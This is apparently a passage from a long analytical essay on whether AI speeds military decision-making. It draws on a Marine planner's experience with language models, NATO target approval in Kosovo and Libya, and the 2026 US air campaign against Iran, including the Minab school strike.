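It is less clear how much more thorough the agent's game was. Williams and colleagues suggest that the agent's random trials within each turn made the nine turns worth about 900 ordinary ones. But repeated trials with the same probability tables show only the range of results to expect if the tables are right. If the tables overstate how often friendly missiles hit, all 900 results will be too optimistic.

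Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, develops this objection using the Vietnam War. American commanders there measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and even accurate counts would not have measured the enemy's will to keep fighting. Gallitelli, an Italian Army officer, still thinks numbers are useful, and cites research on 752 battles that supports the use of force ratios and casualty estimates. He worries that a staff will give too little weight to whatever the software can't count, such as morale or unexpected enemy actions.

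NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment on November 28, 2025, to test whether people and AI could work together in one, according to its *From Strategy to Code* (2025). War Room (2026) reported that a few seminars at the US Army War College used language models to speed up decisions about the results of each move. A test of a whole campaign plan would have to run from the first guidance to an approved order, including the time spent waiting and the disputes with other headquarters.

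### The willingness to say no

Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, doubts that faster drafting solves the main problem. *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) draws on his team's regular use of language models for campaign planning. The team worked mostly in Maven Smart System, which gave it access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

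Denzel agrees that AI greatly reduced the time and effort needed to write and revise a coherent plan, but he objects to the kind of plan it tends to produce. The models produced balanced sets of objectives and long lists of tasks, which seemed complete and were easy to defend. But a commander who gives every goal equal weight has not set a priority. Data cannot show whether the ports matter more than the aircraft, so someone with authority has to choose and take responsibility for the result. He writes that the main shortage in headquarters is now "the willingness to say no" rather than time.

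In his view, slow drafting had a hidden benefit because it forced planners to dwell on difficult questions. When a fluent plan is ready within an hour, the staff can brief it to the commander before anyone has argued about what to give up. Weist and Kepley recognize the same danger but think careful human review can deal with it. Denzel is less confident, having seen staffs accept a coherent AI recommendation in place of a decision.

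Denzel's best example comes from his own headquarters, which handles military readiness, relations with Japan, policy and diplomacy under several different authorities. The models kept proposing tidy descriptions of its purpose that ranked one role below another. Because new drafts took almost no effort, the planners compared many of them and looked for where each failed. They then advised the commander to keep three separate roles, each with its own priorities. AI had helped them identify the decision the commander needed to make. The commander chose not to rank the roles, which fits awkwardly with Denzel's call for clear priorities.

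Denzel's account draws on one officer's experience in a peacetime headquarters, without timings or a comparison group. Some of the blandness he describes may come from the instructions given to the model. A model will produce a lopsided plan if the staff tells it to abandon the ports and send every aircraft against the air defenses. In that case, though, the staff has made the choice itself, as Denzel would point out.

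His argument is stronger on who must choose than on how long choosing takes. A commander with full authority might rank two goals in a minute. Getting other commands and allied governments to accept the ranking could take weeks, and better draft plans would help only if they disagreed because they lacked information. AI could therefore shorten planning a great deal in a headquarters that controls its own forces, but much less in one that has to bargain for them.

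Denzel wants staffs to give up some of the speed they gain. He advises them to present several plans, show where each one fails, and spend more time on the choices this exposes. A staff that followed his advice might take as long to produce a campaign plan as it does now.

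## Allied approval of targets in Kosovo and Libya

In 1999 NATO's commanders had to bargain with allied governments over what they could bomb. On March 24 the alliance began an air war against Yugoslavia to stop its president, Slobodan Milosevic, from attacking and expelling the ethnic Albanians of Kosovo, a province of Serbia. NATO's leaders expected him to give in within days, but the bombing lasted 78 days. The alliance then had 19 members and could act only if none of them objected. American officers complained afterwards that the need for agreement had made them lose targets, surprise and time. When NATO bombed Libya in 2011, governments let commanders choose more of the targets.

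Both campaigns predate today's AI, but they show how long strategic approval of a target can take, which the Army and Air Force experiments did not measure.

### From nomination to approval

*NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth, 2001) describes an approval process that began at an American intelligence center in Molesworth, England, where analysts collected satellite pictures, drone video and other reports on possible targets. The United States proposed most of the targets because it owned most of the satellites and drones. Planners at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium and an American headquarters in Stuttgart then built a file on each target, covering its military value and the likely harm to civilians. Lawyers checked each target against the laws of war.

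A joint board reviewed the file and passed it to Admiral James Ellis in Naples, who commanded the American task force. Ellis sent his recommendations to General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, and Clark reviewed every target himself. Sensitive targets also went to Washington, London and Paris. Staffs in Germany and on a Navy command ship then picked aim points and weapons.

Political leaders could still withdraw a target at this stage. Planners sometimes put a strike into the daily air tasking order before anyone had approved it, then removed it at the last minute when approval did not come. This wasted part of the 72 hours it took to prepare the order.

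### How one ally could block a target

The North Atlantic Council, where every NATO member has a veto, decided when the Kosovo air campaign could move to a new phase. The first phase covered air defenses and some command posts. In late March, after more than eight hours of argument, the council approved the second phase, which added Yugoslav forces in Kosovo and more fixed targets in Serbia. It never formally approved the third phase, which covered military targets throughout Yugoslavia, but from March 30 it let the campaign proceed as if it had.

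Most governments voted only on categories of targets like these. According to Lambeth, only Britain, France and the United States reviewed individual aim points. They claimed this right for targets of high political significance or near civilians. France also insisted on reviewing targets in Montenegro, Serbia's partner in the Yugoslav federation.

An ally could also object by forbidding strikes on a particular target from bases on its soil, or by refusing to send its own aircraft while letting others go. Lambeth reports that the Dutch government would not agree to the bombing of Milosevic's palace because it contained a Rembrandt. That is hard to reconcile with a review limited to three capitals, and GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001) likewise describes alliance members in general as taking part in approving individual targets. In practice, more governments probably had a say than the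 formal rule allowed, because Clark needed all 19 to keep supporting the war.

### What Short and Clark wanted

Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the air forces under Ellis, wanted to hit Belgrade hard from the first night by bombing power plants, bridges and government ministries. He thought pressure on the leadership would end the war, and he saw little point in hunting for tanks that the Yugoslav army had hidden in barns and forests. He argued that ten sorties against Belgrade would all hit something that mattered, while ten sent to Kosovo might find one tank or none.

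Clark gave priority to attacking the Yugoslav army in Kosovo. According to *Disjointed War*, a RAND study for the US Army (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002), he believed that Milosevic could not risk losing it, and he was under political pressure to show results against the troops who were expelling people. The allies preferred attacking the army to punishing Serbs in general, since they hoped to bring Yugoslavia back into Europe and might have to help pay for rebuilding it.

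Generals Clark and Short argued in front of their colleagues in daily videoconferences. Clark outranked Short and won, and about half of Short's ground-attack sorties went to Kosovo for most of the war. Clark also went through the target list line by line, asking whether a building was an apartment block or whether an aim point could move 100 feet. Part of the delay and much of the disagreement therefore arose within the American chain of command, before any ally had seen the targets.

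Short turned out to be right about the tanks. Lambeth calls the effort against troops in the field essentially a failure, and many of the supposed tanks that pilots hit were decoys. Lambeth wrote for the US Air Force, which might help explain his sympathy for Short, but Nardulli and colleagues also found that the army in Kosovo survived largely intact.

### How approvals widened over 78 days

By Lambeth's count, NATO had approved only 51 targets when the war began, of which 35 belonged to the air defenses and two were industrial. Hitting them took three nights. By the end of the first week Clark had about 100 targets, and he went back to the council for broader authority. The council let him choose his own targets among air defenses, command posts, troops in the field and their supplies. The more sensitive targets still had to go to the three capitals.

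The list of approved targets stayed short compared with the number of aircraft. In one 24-hour period in the third week, NATO flew 439 sorties and attacked 28 targets. By the end of the first month, as many as 80 percent of the strikes had gone to fixed targets that NATO had already hit at least once. Serb repairs explain some of this, but Lambeth attributes most of it to the small number of approved targets, the slowness of approval and Clark's wish to keep bombing anyway. When Clark asked for 300 more aircraft in April, Ellis and Short advised against it, partly because they did not have enough approved targets for the additional planes.

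Allied governments became more willing in late April to accept attacks on industry, communications and the property of Milosevic's circle. Television pictures of refugees had hardened public opinion, and at a summit in Washington the allied leaders resolved that NATO would not lose. The list of possible targets grew from 169 to more than 976 by June, but Lambeth warns that getting each one approved remained hard until the end of the campaign. GAO found that even then, commanders could approve on their own authority only fixed military targets where a strike posed a low risk to civilians.

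The histories give enough dates to work out how long a few targets waited.

| Target | Wait | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Podgorica airfield, most valuable shelter | same afternoon | none |
| Podgorica airfield, remaining aim points | 48 hours | target analysis and a lack of free aircraft |
| State television in Belgrade | three to four weeks | political permission |
| Milosevic's villa at Dobanovci | more than a month | political permission |
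| Lasting damage to the power grid | until day 62 | French objections, at least at first |

Political approval evidently could be quick when the danger to allied troops was plain. France had wanted to review every target in Montenegro, but Yugoslav aircraft at the Podgorica airfield there could threaten American troops arriving in Albania. Clark ordered a strike by videoconference on April 15, and Navy jets carried it out the same day. Planners had identified only half of the aim points they needed to shut the airfield down, so the rest of the attack had to wait for their analysis and for more aircraft.

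The television station took much longer to approve. *Close Call* (Sloyan, 1999) recounts that in the first week two stealth aircraft took off to bomb its headquarters, where Western journalists filed their reports, but turned back when they were minutes away. In the third week, NATO's political leaders were still refusing Clark permission to attack the network. NATO hit the station in late April and killed 16 people who worked there. The governments that hesitated had a serious reason, since Amnesty International considered the attack a violation of the laws of war.

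### Belgrade's electricity

Belgrade's power grid is the best-documented case of one ally holding up a target. American forces had attacked Baghdad's electricity supply in the opening hours of the 1991 Gulf War. Short wanted to do the same in Belgrade, but the French president, Jacques Chirac, opposed any high-explosive attack that would disable the grid for long.

American planners worked with French officers to find something Chirac could accept. He agreed to a then-secret cluster bomb that scatters carbon-graphite threads over power lines and short-circuits them without destroying the equipment. On May 3, the 41st day of the war, stealth aircraft dropped these bombs on five transformer yards and cut off power to 70 percent of the country. About 500 workers cleared enough of the threads to restart the equipment within 15 hours. After a similar attack on May 8, they did so within four hours.

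On May 24, day 62 of the campaign, NATO began three nights of heavier attacks that severely damaged the grid and left 80 percent of Serbia without electricity. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms on June 3.

That timing seems to support Short, but several other things happened in those weeks. An international tribunal indicted Milosevic for war crimes, Russia stopped backing him, and NATO governments began to talk seriously about an invasion. Lambeth gives the bombing the most credit but doesn't treat any single strike as decisive. Nardulli and colleagues add that the blackouts probably hurt civilians more than the army, which was more likely to have backup generators. Millions of people also lost their water supply. Chirac objected on the question of how much suffering NATO should cause, and an earlier or better target file would not have resolved that.

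The carbon bomb overcame allied objections for a while. Finding a weapon with a milder effect was technical work, and doing it sooner might have brought forward the attack of May 3. But faster technical work could not have replaced the political decision to do lasting damage three weeks later.

### Libya in 2011

NATO's war in Libya began with a clearer mandate. *Precision and Purpose* (Mueller, 2015) dates the air war from March 19 to October 31, 2011, including the first days before NATO took command. The UN Security Council had authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians from the forces of Muammar Qaddafi and ruled out a foreign occupation. NATO's council approved rules of engagement based on that mandate and left the choice of targets within those rules to the operation's commander, the Canadian general Charles Bouchard.

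A tank shelling a town clearly fell within the mandate, but command bunkers in Tripoli were more debatable. Russia and other critics accused NATO of going beyond the protection of civilians and campaigning to overthrow Qaddafi. But the council did not have to settle that argument again for each bunker.

In Libya, each country that flew strikes kept a veto over its own aircraft through a representative, called a red card holder, at the air operations center in Italy. The representative could refuse a target that broke national rules or seemed too risky, and the center could then offer it to another country. In Kosovo, a French objection could keep a target off the list for the whole alliance. A red card in Libya usually meant only that another country's aircraft had to fly the strike, which takes much less time as long as another country has a suitable aircraft and bomb available.

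Ministers also settled some questions in advance. In Britain, they limited the risk to civilians that commanders could accept and kept decisions on more sensitive targets for themselves. This was another case of pre-delegation, with national limits added to the alliance's own rules. Commanders could strike an isolated ammunition dump without asking ministers, but a strike on a headquarters in a residential street might have to wait for their approval.

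The countries with the strongest doubts mostly did not take part in the bombing, so they had no reason to block targets. Germany abstained in the Security Council vote and stayed out of the air operation. Dutch fighters patrolled the no-fly zone but dropped no bombs, and Sweden, not yet a NATO member, flew only reconnaissance. In a speech in Brussels that June, US defense secretary Robert Gates complained that fewer than half of NATO's 28 members were participating and fewer than a third were willing to fly strikes. Limited participation made approval quicker but left a few air forces to do most of the work.

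Dynamic targeting mattered more in Libya than in a campaign against fixed sites because Qaddafi's troops used pickup trucks and moved among civilians. Crews often took off without an assigned target and waited for one to appear. Early on, the center had too few people trained for this kind of targeting. Gates said in the same speech that it was designed for more than 300 sorties a day and was struggling to launch about 150. The alliance brought in targeting specialists, mostly American, and from late April the United States supplied armed Predator drones, which could keep watching a vehicle while officers checked what it was. Both changes saved time, but the same people still had to agree to a strike.

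Target approval was less slow in Libya than in Kosovo, mainly because governments had agreed on the limits beforehand and one country's refusal did not stop the others. Even with easier approval, the air war lasted 227 days, almost three times as long as the one over Kosovo. Qaddafi's opponents had to win on the ground, and however quickly NATO bombed, Tripoli could not fall to them until they had organized, armed themselves and advanced.

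### Lost surprise and a united alliance

Short was the bluntest critic of political control. In October 1999, according to CBS News' *U.S. General Raps France*, he told a Senate committee that French vetoes of important targets had lengthened the war and put pilots in more danger. Tully (1999) adds that Short thought Washington should have put political pressure on France. Many other American participants told GAO that a campaign run according to military doctrine would probably have been shorter, done less damage to Yugoslavia and exposed allied forces to less risk.

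The slow start also lost the advantage of surprise and gave Yugoslav troops time to scatter and hide. After a weak first month, Milosevic had reason to think he could outlast the bombing. Sharing targets with many governments may also have given him advance warning of strikes. Cruise missiles hit two empty Interior Ministry buildings in Belgrade that had been full of employees 24 hours earlier. Clark later said at least one ally had leaked target information.

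NATO could hardly have fought the Kosovo campaign without the allies' consent. The United States supplied 700 of the 1,055 aircraft and over 90 percent of the refueling planes, according to RAND's *Operation Allied Force*, so it might have had enough aircraft without most of the other allies, but it needed their airfields. Strike aircraft flew from 15 bases, most of them in Europe, and tankers operated from eight countries. If Italy had closed its airfields over a target it could not justify to its own public, the campaign would have lost far more sorties than it lost to any veto. Nardulli and colleagues note that bombing without ground troops was the only course every ally agreed to.

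American politics also limited the war. President Clinton publicly ruled out sending ground troops to fight. In late April a resolution authorizing the air war failed in the House of Representatives on a 213 to 213 tie. Short recalled hearing before the war that two or three nights of bombing was all Washington could stand. It would be wrong to count all of these limits as delay by allies.

GAO concludes that the alliance stayed united "perhaps because of" its departures from doctrine. The caution is justified, because it is impossible to know whether Greece or Germany would have withdrawn support if the bombing had started more heavily. The expulsions did a lot to unite Western opinion, and they might have done so under a heavier bombing plan too. Lambeth dislikes the gradual approach but accepts that it was the only one that looked politically workable at the time.

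The commanders' complaint is most convincing where a delay did nothing to keep the allies united. NATO's leaders had planned for a war of a few days, so they did not have a smoothly running process for developing and reviewing targets until day 37, or a properly ranked target list until day 47. No ally had demanded these delays, and avoiding them would not have lost any votes in the council.

A longer target list would also have helped less than expected. Cloud and other bad weather allowed unimpeded strikes on only 24 of the 78 days, and Short thought about half of the targets he did get were of doubtful value, comparing them to stop signs and fire hydrants. Much of the trouble was that neither the governments nor the generals had agreed on what the bombing was supposed to achieve.

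### What AI could have shortened

AI could have helped most with the work that took until day 37 to organize. Software can search satellite images, assemble a target file, check it against the no-strike list and flag legal questions for a lawyer. At Podgorica, where half of the aim points were missing, this might have saved much of the 48 hours, though the planners would still have had to find aircraft.

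AI could also speed up damage estimates. Analysts in 1999 could already predict how far a blast would reach and at what distance flying glass could still pierce skin. Planners could use these estimates to choose a smaller bomb or a different angle of attack, which often persuaded political leaders to approve sensitive targets. With faster software, a planner could try hundreds of combinations of weapon, angle and time of day instead of a few.

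According to *Bombing by Committee* (Priest, 1999), NATO planners sent Clinton, Chirac and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, a document on the 23-story headquarters of Milosevic's Socialist Party. It put the possible casualties at 50 to 100 government and party employees and another 250 civilians in nearby apartments. If software had found an attack that put 20 neighbors at risk instead of 250, the three leaders might well have agreed sooner. They would still have had to decide whether a political party's offices were a proper target and whether killing its staff was acceptable.

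Sharing intelligence with allies also took time, because moving it from an American secret classification to a NATO one was slow and the allies' computer systems often could not exchange files. A language model can draft a version of a report with the sensitive sources removed, and an officer can check that draft much faster than write one. NATO has since bought its own version of Maven Smart System, which should reduce some of the copying its staffs do between systems.

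But American officials also argued among themselves about which allies should see what. They withheld the details of hundreds of sorties by stealth aircraft and cruise missiles from the rest of NATO, largely for fear of leaks, and a drafting tool cannot settle whether to trust an ally with that kind of information.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a target in central Belgrade takes ten days to approve: two to prepare the file and damage estimate, one to produce a version that allies can read, and seven for the capitals to agree. If AI cut the first three days to three hours, approval would still take just over seven days, making the process only 1.4 times as fast. For a remote barracks that Clark could approve himself, the same software would remove most of the wait. AI would therefore have sped up approval most for the easy targets, not for the ones that Short and Clark kept requesting during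 the war.

More target files could even have slowed approval by allied governments. When Clark ran short of targets, he asked his staff for 5,000. They persuaded him that Serbia did not have that many legitimate ones, so he asked for 2,000. Planners then began to propose sites with no real connection to Yugoslavia's military strength. Modern software could fill such a list in an afternoon. If only a tenth of the 2,000 needed political review and a leader spent five minutes on each, the review would take that leader almost 17 hours.

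How much AI speeds up approval also depends on whether allies trust its output. If French officers doubted an American damage estimate, they would want to repeat it with their own data and methods. They would have had some reason to do so after May 7, 1999, when American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had put a Yugoslav military supply office at the wrong address. None of the later checks caught the mistake. An AI system that drew on the same faulty databases would have produced the wrong target file faster and perhaps made it look more thorough.

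Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, made a broader argument of this kind in his 2020 article *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*. He expects AI to make fighting alongside allies harder in some ways even as it makes each army more effective. Members will adopt it at different speeds and may not want to share the data it needs. AI can also shorten the time available for a decision, while an alliance still needs time to reach agreement, and an enemy can use faked information to make allies distrust one another. Kosovo fits his concern about sharing well, since the Americans told their allies least about their most advanced aircraft. His point about time applies less to Kosovo than it would to an alliance under missile attack, because NATO chose when to bomb and the French government did not have to answer within minutes.

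The Libyan arrangement would probably suit AI better than the Kosovan one. Once governments have written down what risk they accept, software can compare each target with those limits in seconds and send only the exceptions to a minister. But the limits can change quickly. After American F-16s attacked what the pilots took for a military convoy near Djakovica in Kosovo, reportedly killing more than 60 refugees, NATO tightened its rules of engagement. Pilots now had to ask the air operations center before attacking any target that wasn't clearly military, and Short often made the decision himself after checking drone video. Nardulli and colleagues found that it took from tens of minutes to several hours to fire at troops in the field after a sensor reported them, and that rapid radar data was often useless because someone had to see the target. Pilots circling over Kosovo often ran low on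 fuel before they got an answer and had to leave to find a tanker.

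## The 2026 air war against Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Unlike NATO's commanders over Kosovo, the Americans did not need 19 governments to agree to their targets, and they had the Maven Smart System from the first day. If faster engagements bring an advantage across a whole campaign, that advantage should be visible in this war.

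Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the operation as head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), says it achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days. In early December, more than nine months after the first strikes, the war still had no settlement.

### 13,000 targets in 38 days

President Donald Trump gave the order on the afternoon of February 27, Washington time, and the first strikes followed about nine and a half hours later. Within a day US forces had hit more than 1,000 targets, and the joint attack had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

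After that the pace fell. CENTCOM claimed strikes on 5,000 targets in the first ten days (Mobility Engineering Tech, *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*). Its count was about 6,000 after 13 days (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days*, 2026) and more than 11,000 after 29 days (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days*, 2026).

| Days into the campaign | Targets so far | Average per day since the previous count |
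|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 440 |
| 13 | 6,000 | 330 |
| 29 | 11,000 | 310 |
| 38 | 13,000 | 220 |

The totals are rounded, and a base with six buildings could count as one target or as six. Even so, US forces hit about half as many targets a day at the end as on days two to ten. Their software had not become slower, so the decline was probably because planners had spent longest preparing the opening strikes and had put the most valuable fixed targets first.

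On April 8 General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, meaning they had emerged during the fighting, according to LatestLY. Staffs had presumably planned the other 9,000 or so in advance. Sensor-to-shooter time matters most for the dynamic targets, which averaged about 105 a day.

### How much of the pace came from AI

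Officials gave Maven Smart System much of the credit. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the operation had "leveraged" the system for strike missions across the whole battle space. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that it helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons. One source said that the system, together with Anthropic's language model Claude, had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations". Hvylya quotes this from The Washington Post but doesn't specify which plan had previously taken weeks or how long it took in Iran.

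CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* makes the most specific claim, that the first day's 1,000 targets were ten times what was possible before Maven existed. It does not explain where the older capacity of about 100 comes from. Central Command had already told GAO in 2025 that it could act on ten times as many targets in a day, so the tenfold figure may be an estimate from before the war.

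The Pentagon also published usage figures for the software. Classified use rose 89 percent from one month to the next, and at the peak the system handled about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day. CSIS estimates that it had roughly 80,000 users, or about 250,000 tokens per user per day, which is close to the figure Breaking Defense gives for a heavy civilian user. The figures show that staffs relied on the system, but the Pentagon declined to give examples of what it had produced in Iran.

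Several other factors explain the pace at least as well. Central Command described its forces as the largest regional concentration of American firepower in a generation. They included three types of heavy bomber, ship-launched missiles and, for the first time in combat, cheap American one-way attack drones. Chomsky's *Operation Epic Fury* gives a White House total of more than 10,200 air sorties. Central Command had counted more than 11,000 combat flights ten days earlier, so it and the White House must define a flight differently.

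Much of the target list was also old. Former officials told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that the United States had compiled it over decades, and that AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco noted in July that the air tasking cycle still officially took 72 hours. If the operations center kept to that cycle, planners were already working on the orders for the first three days of the war before the first bomb fell.

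During the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO had far more sorties than approved targets. The Americans in 2026 could use almost every sortie for a new target because they had a ready target list and political permission to strike, and they would have had that advantage even with 1999 software.

Suppose, as a rough guess, that without AI the Americans would have hit all 9,000 planned targets but only a quarter of the 4,000 dynamic ones. They would then have hit 10,000 targets instead of 13,000, so AI would have raised the total by 30 percent. The true effect could be larger, since the software also helped staffs prepare planned strikes. But these numbers would be hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain for the campaign.

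Processing targets probably did not limit the pace of strikes either. The Army wants its firing units to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, but US forces hit about 42 targets an hour on the busiest day over Iran and about 14 an hour over the whole campaign. The limit was more likely the number of aircraft, weapons and targets worth hitting.

The clearest gain from AI came in a different step, warning aircrews of threats. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command as saying that warnings that once took 20 or 30 minutes to reach the cockpit now took two or three seconds. In 20 to 30 minutes, an aircraft at 600 kilometers an hour flies 200 to 300 kilometers, far enough to enter the range of a missile battery that intelligence staff already knew about.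 No general or minister has to approve a warning, so the pilot gets nearly all of the time saved.

### How tempo should help

A faster campaign should gain an advantage by striking before the enemy can move, repair or reorganize, though speed affects each of these differently.

Responding faster to a mobile target helps only if the strike lands before the target reaches shelter. If a missile launcher needs 30 minutes after firing to reach a tunnel, an air force that takes 60 minutes to find and hit it will always miss. Cutting the response to 40 minutes changes nothing, but cutting it to 25 lets the air force hit the launcher before it escapes. A further cut to five minutes adds little, unless it stops a second launch.

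Repair is a race. If the enemy has N launchers, loses k of them a day and repairs or replaces r, the number of days until none are left is

T = N/(k − r)

If a force of 200 launchers loses 12 a day and replaces 4, it lasts 25 days. If the attacker doubles its rate to 24 a day, the force lasts only 10 days. Doubling the tempo destroys the force 2.5 times as fast because the enemy also has less time for repairs. But when the bombing stops, losses end while replacements continue. At 4 launchers a day, the enemy could have all 200 back after 50 days of ceasefire.

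Reorganizing is the hardest of the three to measure. Killing a commander helps most if the next attack comes before a replacement takes over. Allen expected a side under this kind of pressure to collapse. That outcome depends on the side needing central direction and having no slower way to fight that still hurts the attacker.

### Missile fire, command and adaptation

The early evidence on missile fire supports the theory. According to Air University, Cooper said in the first days of March that Iran's ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90 percent since the first day of the war and its drone attacks by 83 percent. One would expect such a decline if Iran was losing launchers faster than it could hide them.

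But a count of attacks does not show how many missiles and launchers Iran had left. Iran may have fired its largest salvo first and then saved missiles for a longer war. Israel was also bombing launch sites, so the fall in attacks does not measure American tempo alone. Iran was still firing missiles in late March, after Trump had declared the war won. Iranian state media reported further Iranian attacks on US sites in the Gulf in late June.

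Iran's command also recovered. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, and the armed forces went on fighting. When the two sides agreed on a ceasefire in April, state television read out a statement in the new leader's name telling forces to stop firing for the time being. No new attacks were reported in the Gulf the next day. This suggests that the leadership kept at least some control over its forces, although both sides broke the truce many times afterwards.

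Iran adapted most successfully at sea. It closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf through which much of the world's oil passes. Central Command says US forces damaged or destroyed more than 30 minelayers in the first 13 days and more than 150 Iranian vessels of all kinds in the first 29. Yet on November 29 and December 3, US forces were still destroying sea drones that Iran had sent to lay mines, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

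Accounts differ on how well this worked. CBS News reports that the United States claims to have guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out through the strait in recent months. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, describes the strait as effectively blockaded, with few tankers risking the passage. Either way, Iran found a form of pressure that depends little on fast decisions. A mine can sit in the water for weeks, and a shipping company that fears mines may keep its tankers in port even if there are none.

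### Strikes by the hour, terms by the week

Trump's stated aims were larger than the military's. On March 6 he demanded unconditional surrender. On March 25 Pakistani officials delivered a 15-point American plan under which Iran would end its nuclear program, limit its missiles, reopen the strait and restrict its support for armed groups in the region in return for sanctions relief. Iran refused and, in a counterproposal, asked for reparations, guarantees against another attack and recognition of its sovereignty over the strait.

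Pakistan then brokered a two-week ceasefire, under which Iran was to reopen the strait while the two sides negotiated. Talks in Islamabad failed within days. The United States began a naval blockade but extended the truce. In June the two presidents signed a memorandum that gave them another 60 days to settle the final terms.

| Decision | Date in 2026 | Days since the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Order to attack | February 27 | |
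| First American terms reach Iran | March 25 | 26 |
| Two-week ceasefire | April 8 | 14 |
| Memorandum on ending the war | June 17 | 70 |
| Ceasefire collapses | July 8 | 21 |

In the two weeks between the first terms and the ceasefire, US forces hit roughly 3,000 targets. Meanwhile, negotiators exchanged proposals through intermediaries, and each government had to decide what it could accept. More strikes may have changed what Iran was willing to accept, but they did not shorten the exchange of proposals.

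Some strategic decisions were fast. Trump's order led to strikes within half a day, and he could extend a ceasefire on his own. The slow decisions were those that needed Iran's consent. Unlike in Kosovo, where the delay came from waiting for allies, the pace in this war depended partly on decisions in Tehran, which American software could not speed up.

After fighting resumed in July, Trump declared the ceasefire over but said talks would continue (Holland and Alashray, 2026, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*). Another truce followed in August. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported that two major diplomatic efforts since February had paused the fighting without producing a lasting agreement. In December, Iran's top security official called Iran's seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz non-negotiable.

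By December 4 the war was 279 days old, and the 38 days of Epic Fury made up 14 percent of that. If the campaign had taken no time and everything else had gone the same way, the war would have reached the same point only 1.16 times as fast, according to the speed-up formula. But a quicker or heavier blow might have changed what followed, which is the main point of disagreement about tempo.

### Did tempo work?

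Those who think so judge the campaign by what commanders set out to destroy. According to the War Department, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, Cooper told a Senate committee that his forces had achieved their objectives, "most notably" by degrading Iran's ability to project power outside its borders. Brennan treats the war as a demonstration of what AI can do for an air force, and the cockpit warnings support this. Thirteen American service members had died by the April ceasefire, few for a campaign of this size. On this view, the armed forces gave the president a strong position within six weeks, and whatever happened in the later talks was a failure of diplomacy.

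The word "degrade" weakens this argument because almost any successful strike degrades something. The objective does not specify how much damage would be enough or how long it had to last. A navy can lose 150 vessels and still endanger a strait. Success in 38 days also does not show that tempo was the cause, since a slower campaign with the same bombers and target list might have done similar damage in 60 days.

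Critics judge the war by its political results. In June, Turse (2026) concluded in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives* that Trump had achieved none of the stated goals. Days later, Turse (2026) argued in *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran* that the deal merely restored prewar conditions, with the strait open and no nuclear agreement; the return to those conditions did not last.

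Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, connects this failure to the software. He told O'Connor that targeting systems are designed to produce as many valuable targets as possible, not to assess whether more strikes lead to victory. In his view, leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

An episode in July fits this criticism. According to sources quoted by Axios, Cooper warned leaders in Washington that few targets on the Iranian list were left to hit. American commanders had the same problem in Korea and Afghanistan, as O'Connor points out, so AI did not create it. But software that fills a list faster may bring the problem on sooner. It can also make deciding what to do next easier to postpone, because there is always another day's list to approve.

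Feldstein's evidence about AI's causal role is weaker. American leaders confused destruction with success in Vietnam without AI, and nobody knows what Trump would have demanded from a slower campaign. A very fast engagement cycle, backed by overwhelming firepower, was not enough to get Iran to accept the American terms, but that is not evidence that a slower one would have done better.

### The school in Minab

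At about 11:22 on the first morning, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from Iran's regular army. The building had once been inside the compound, but by October 2016 a wall divided it from the rest.

Trump at first blamed Iran. On March 11, The Intercept (2026) reported that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. One official called it a "targeting error" and said that Central Command had used long-outdated coordinates from another defense agency.

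Three sources later told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that staff had ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that the military had also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

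Software's role is disputed. Albergotti's sources blamed people, saying that the compound would have been a deliberate target from the old list and that human reviewers would have rechecked it 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Computer vision could have detected the added walls by comparing new and old satellite images, but it was unclear whether anyone had requested this comparison. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame, and that Claude does not directly create targets.

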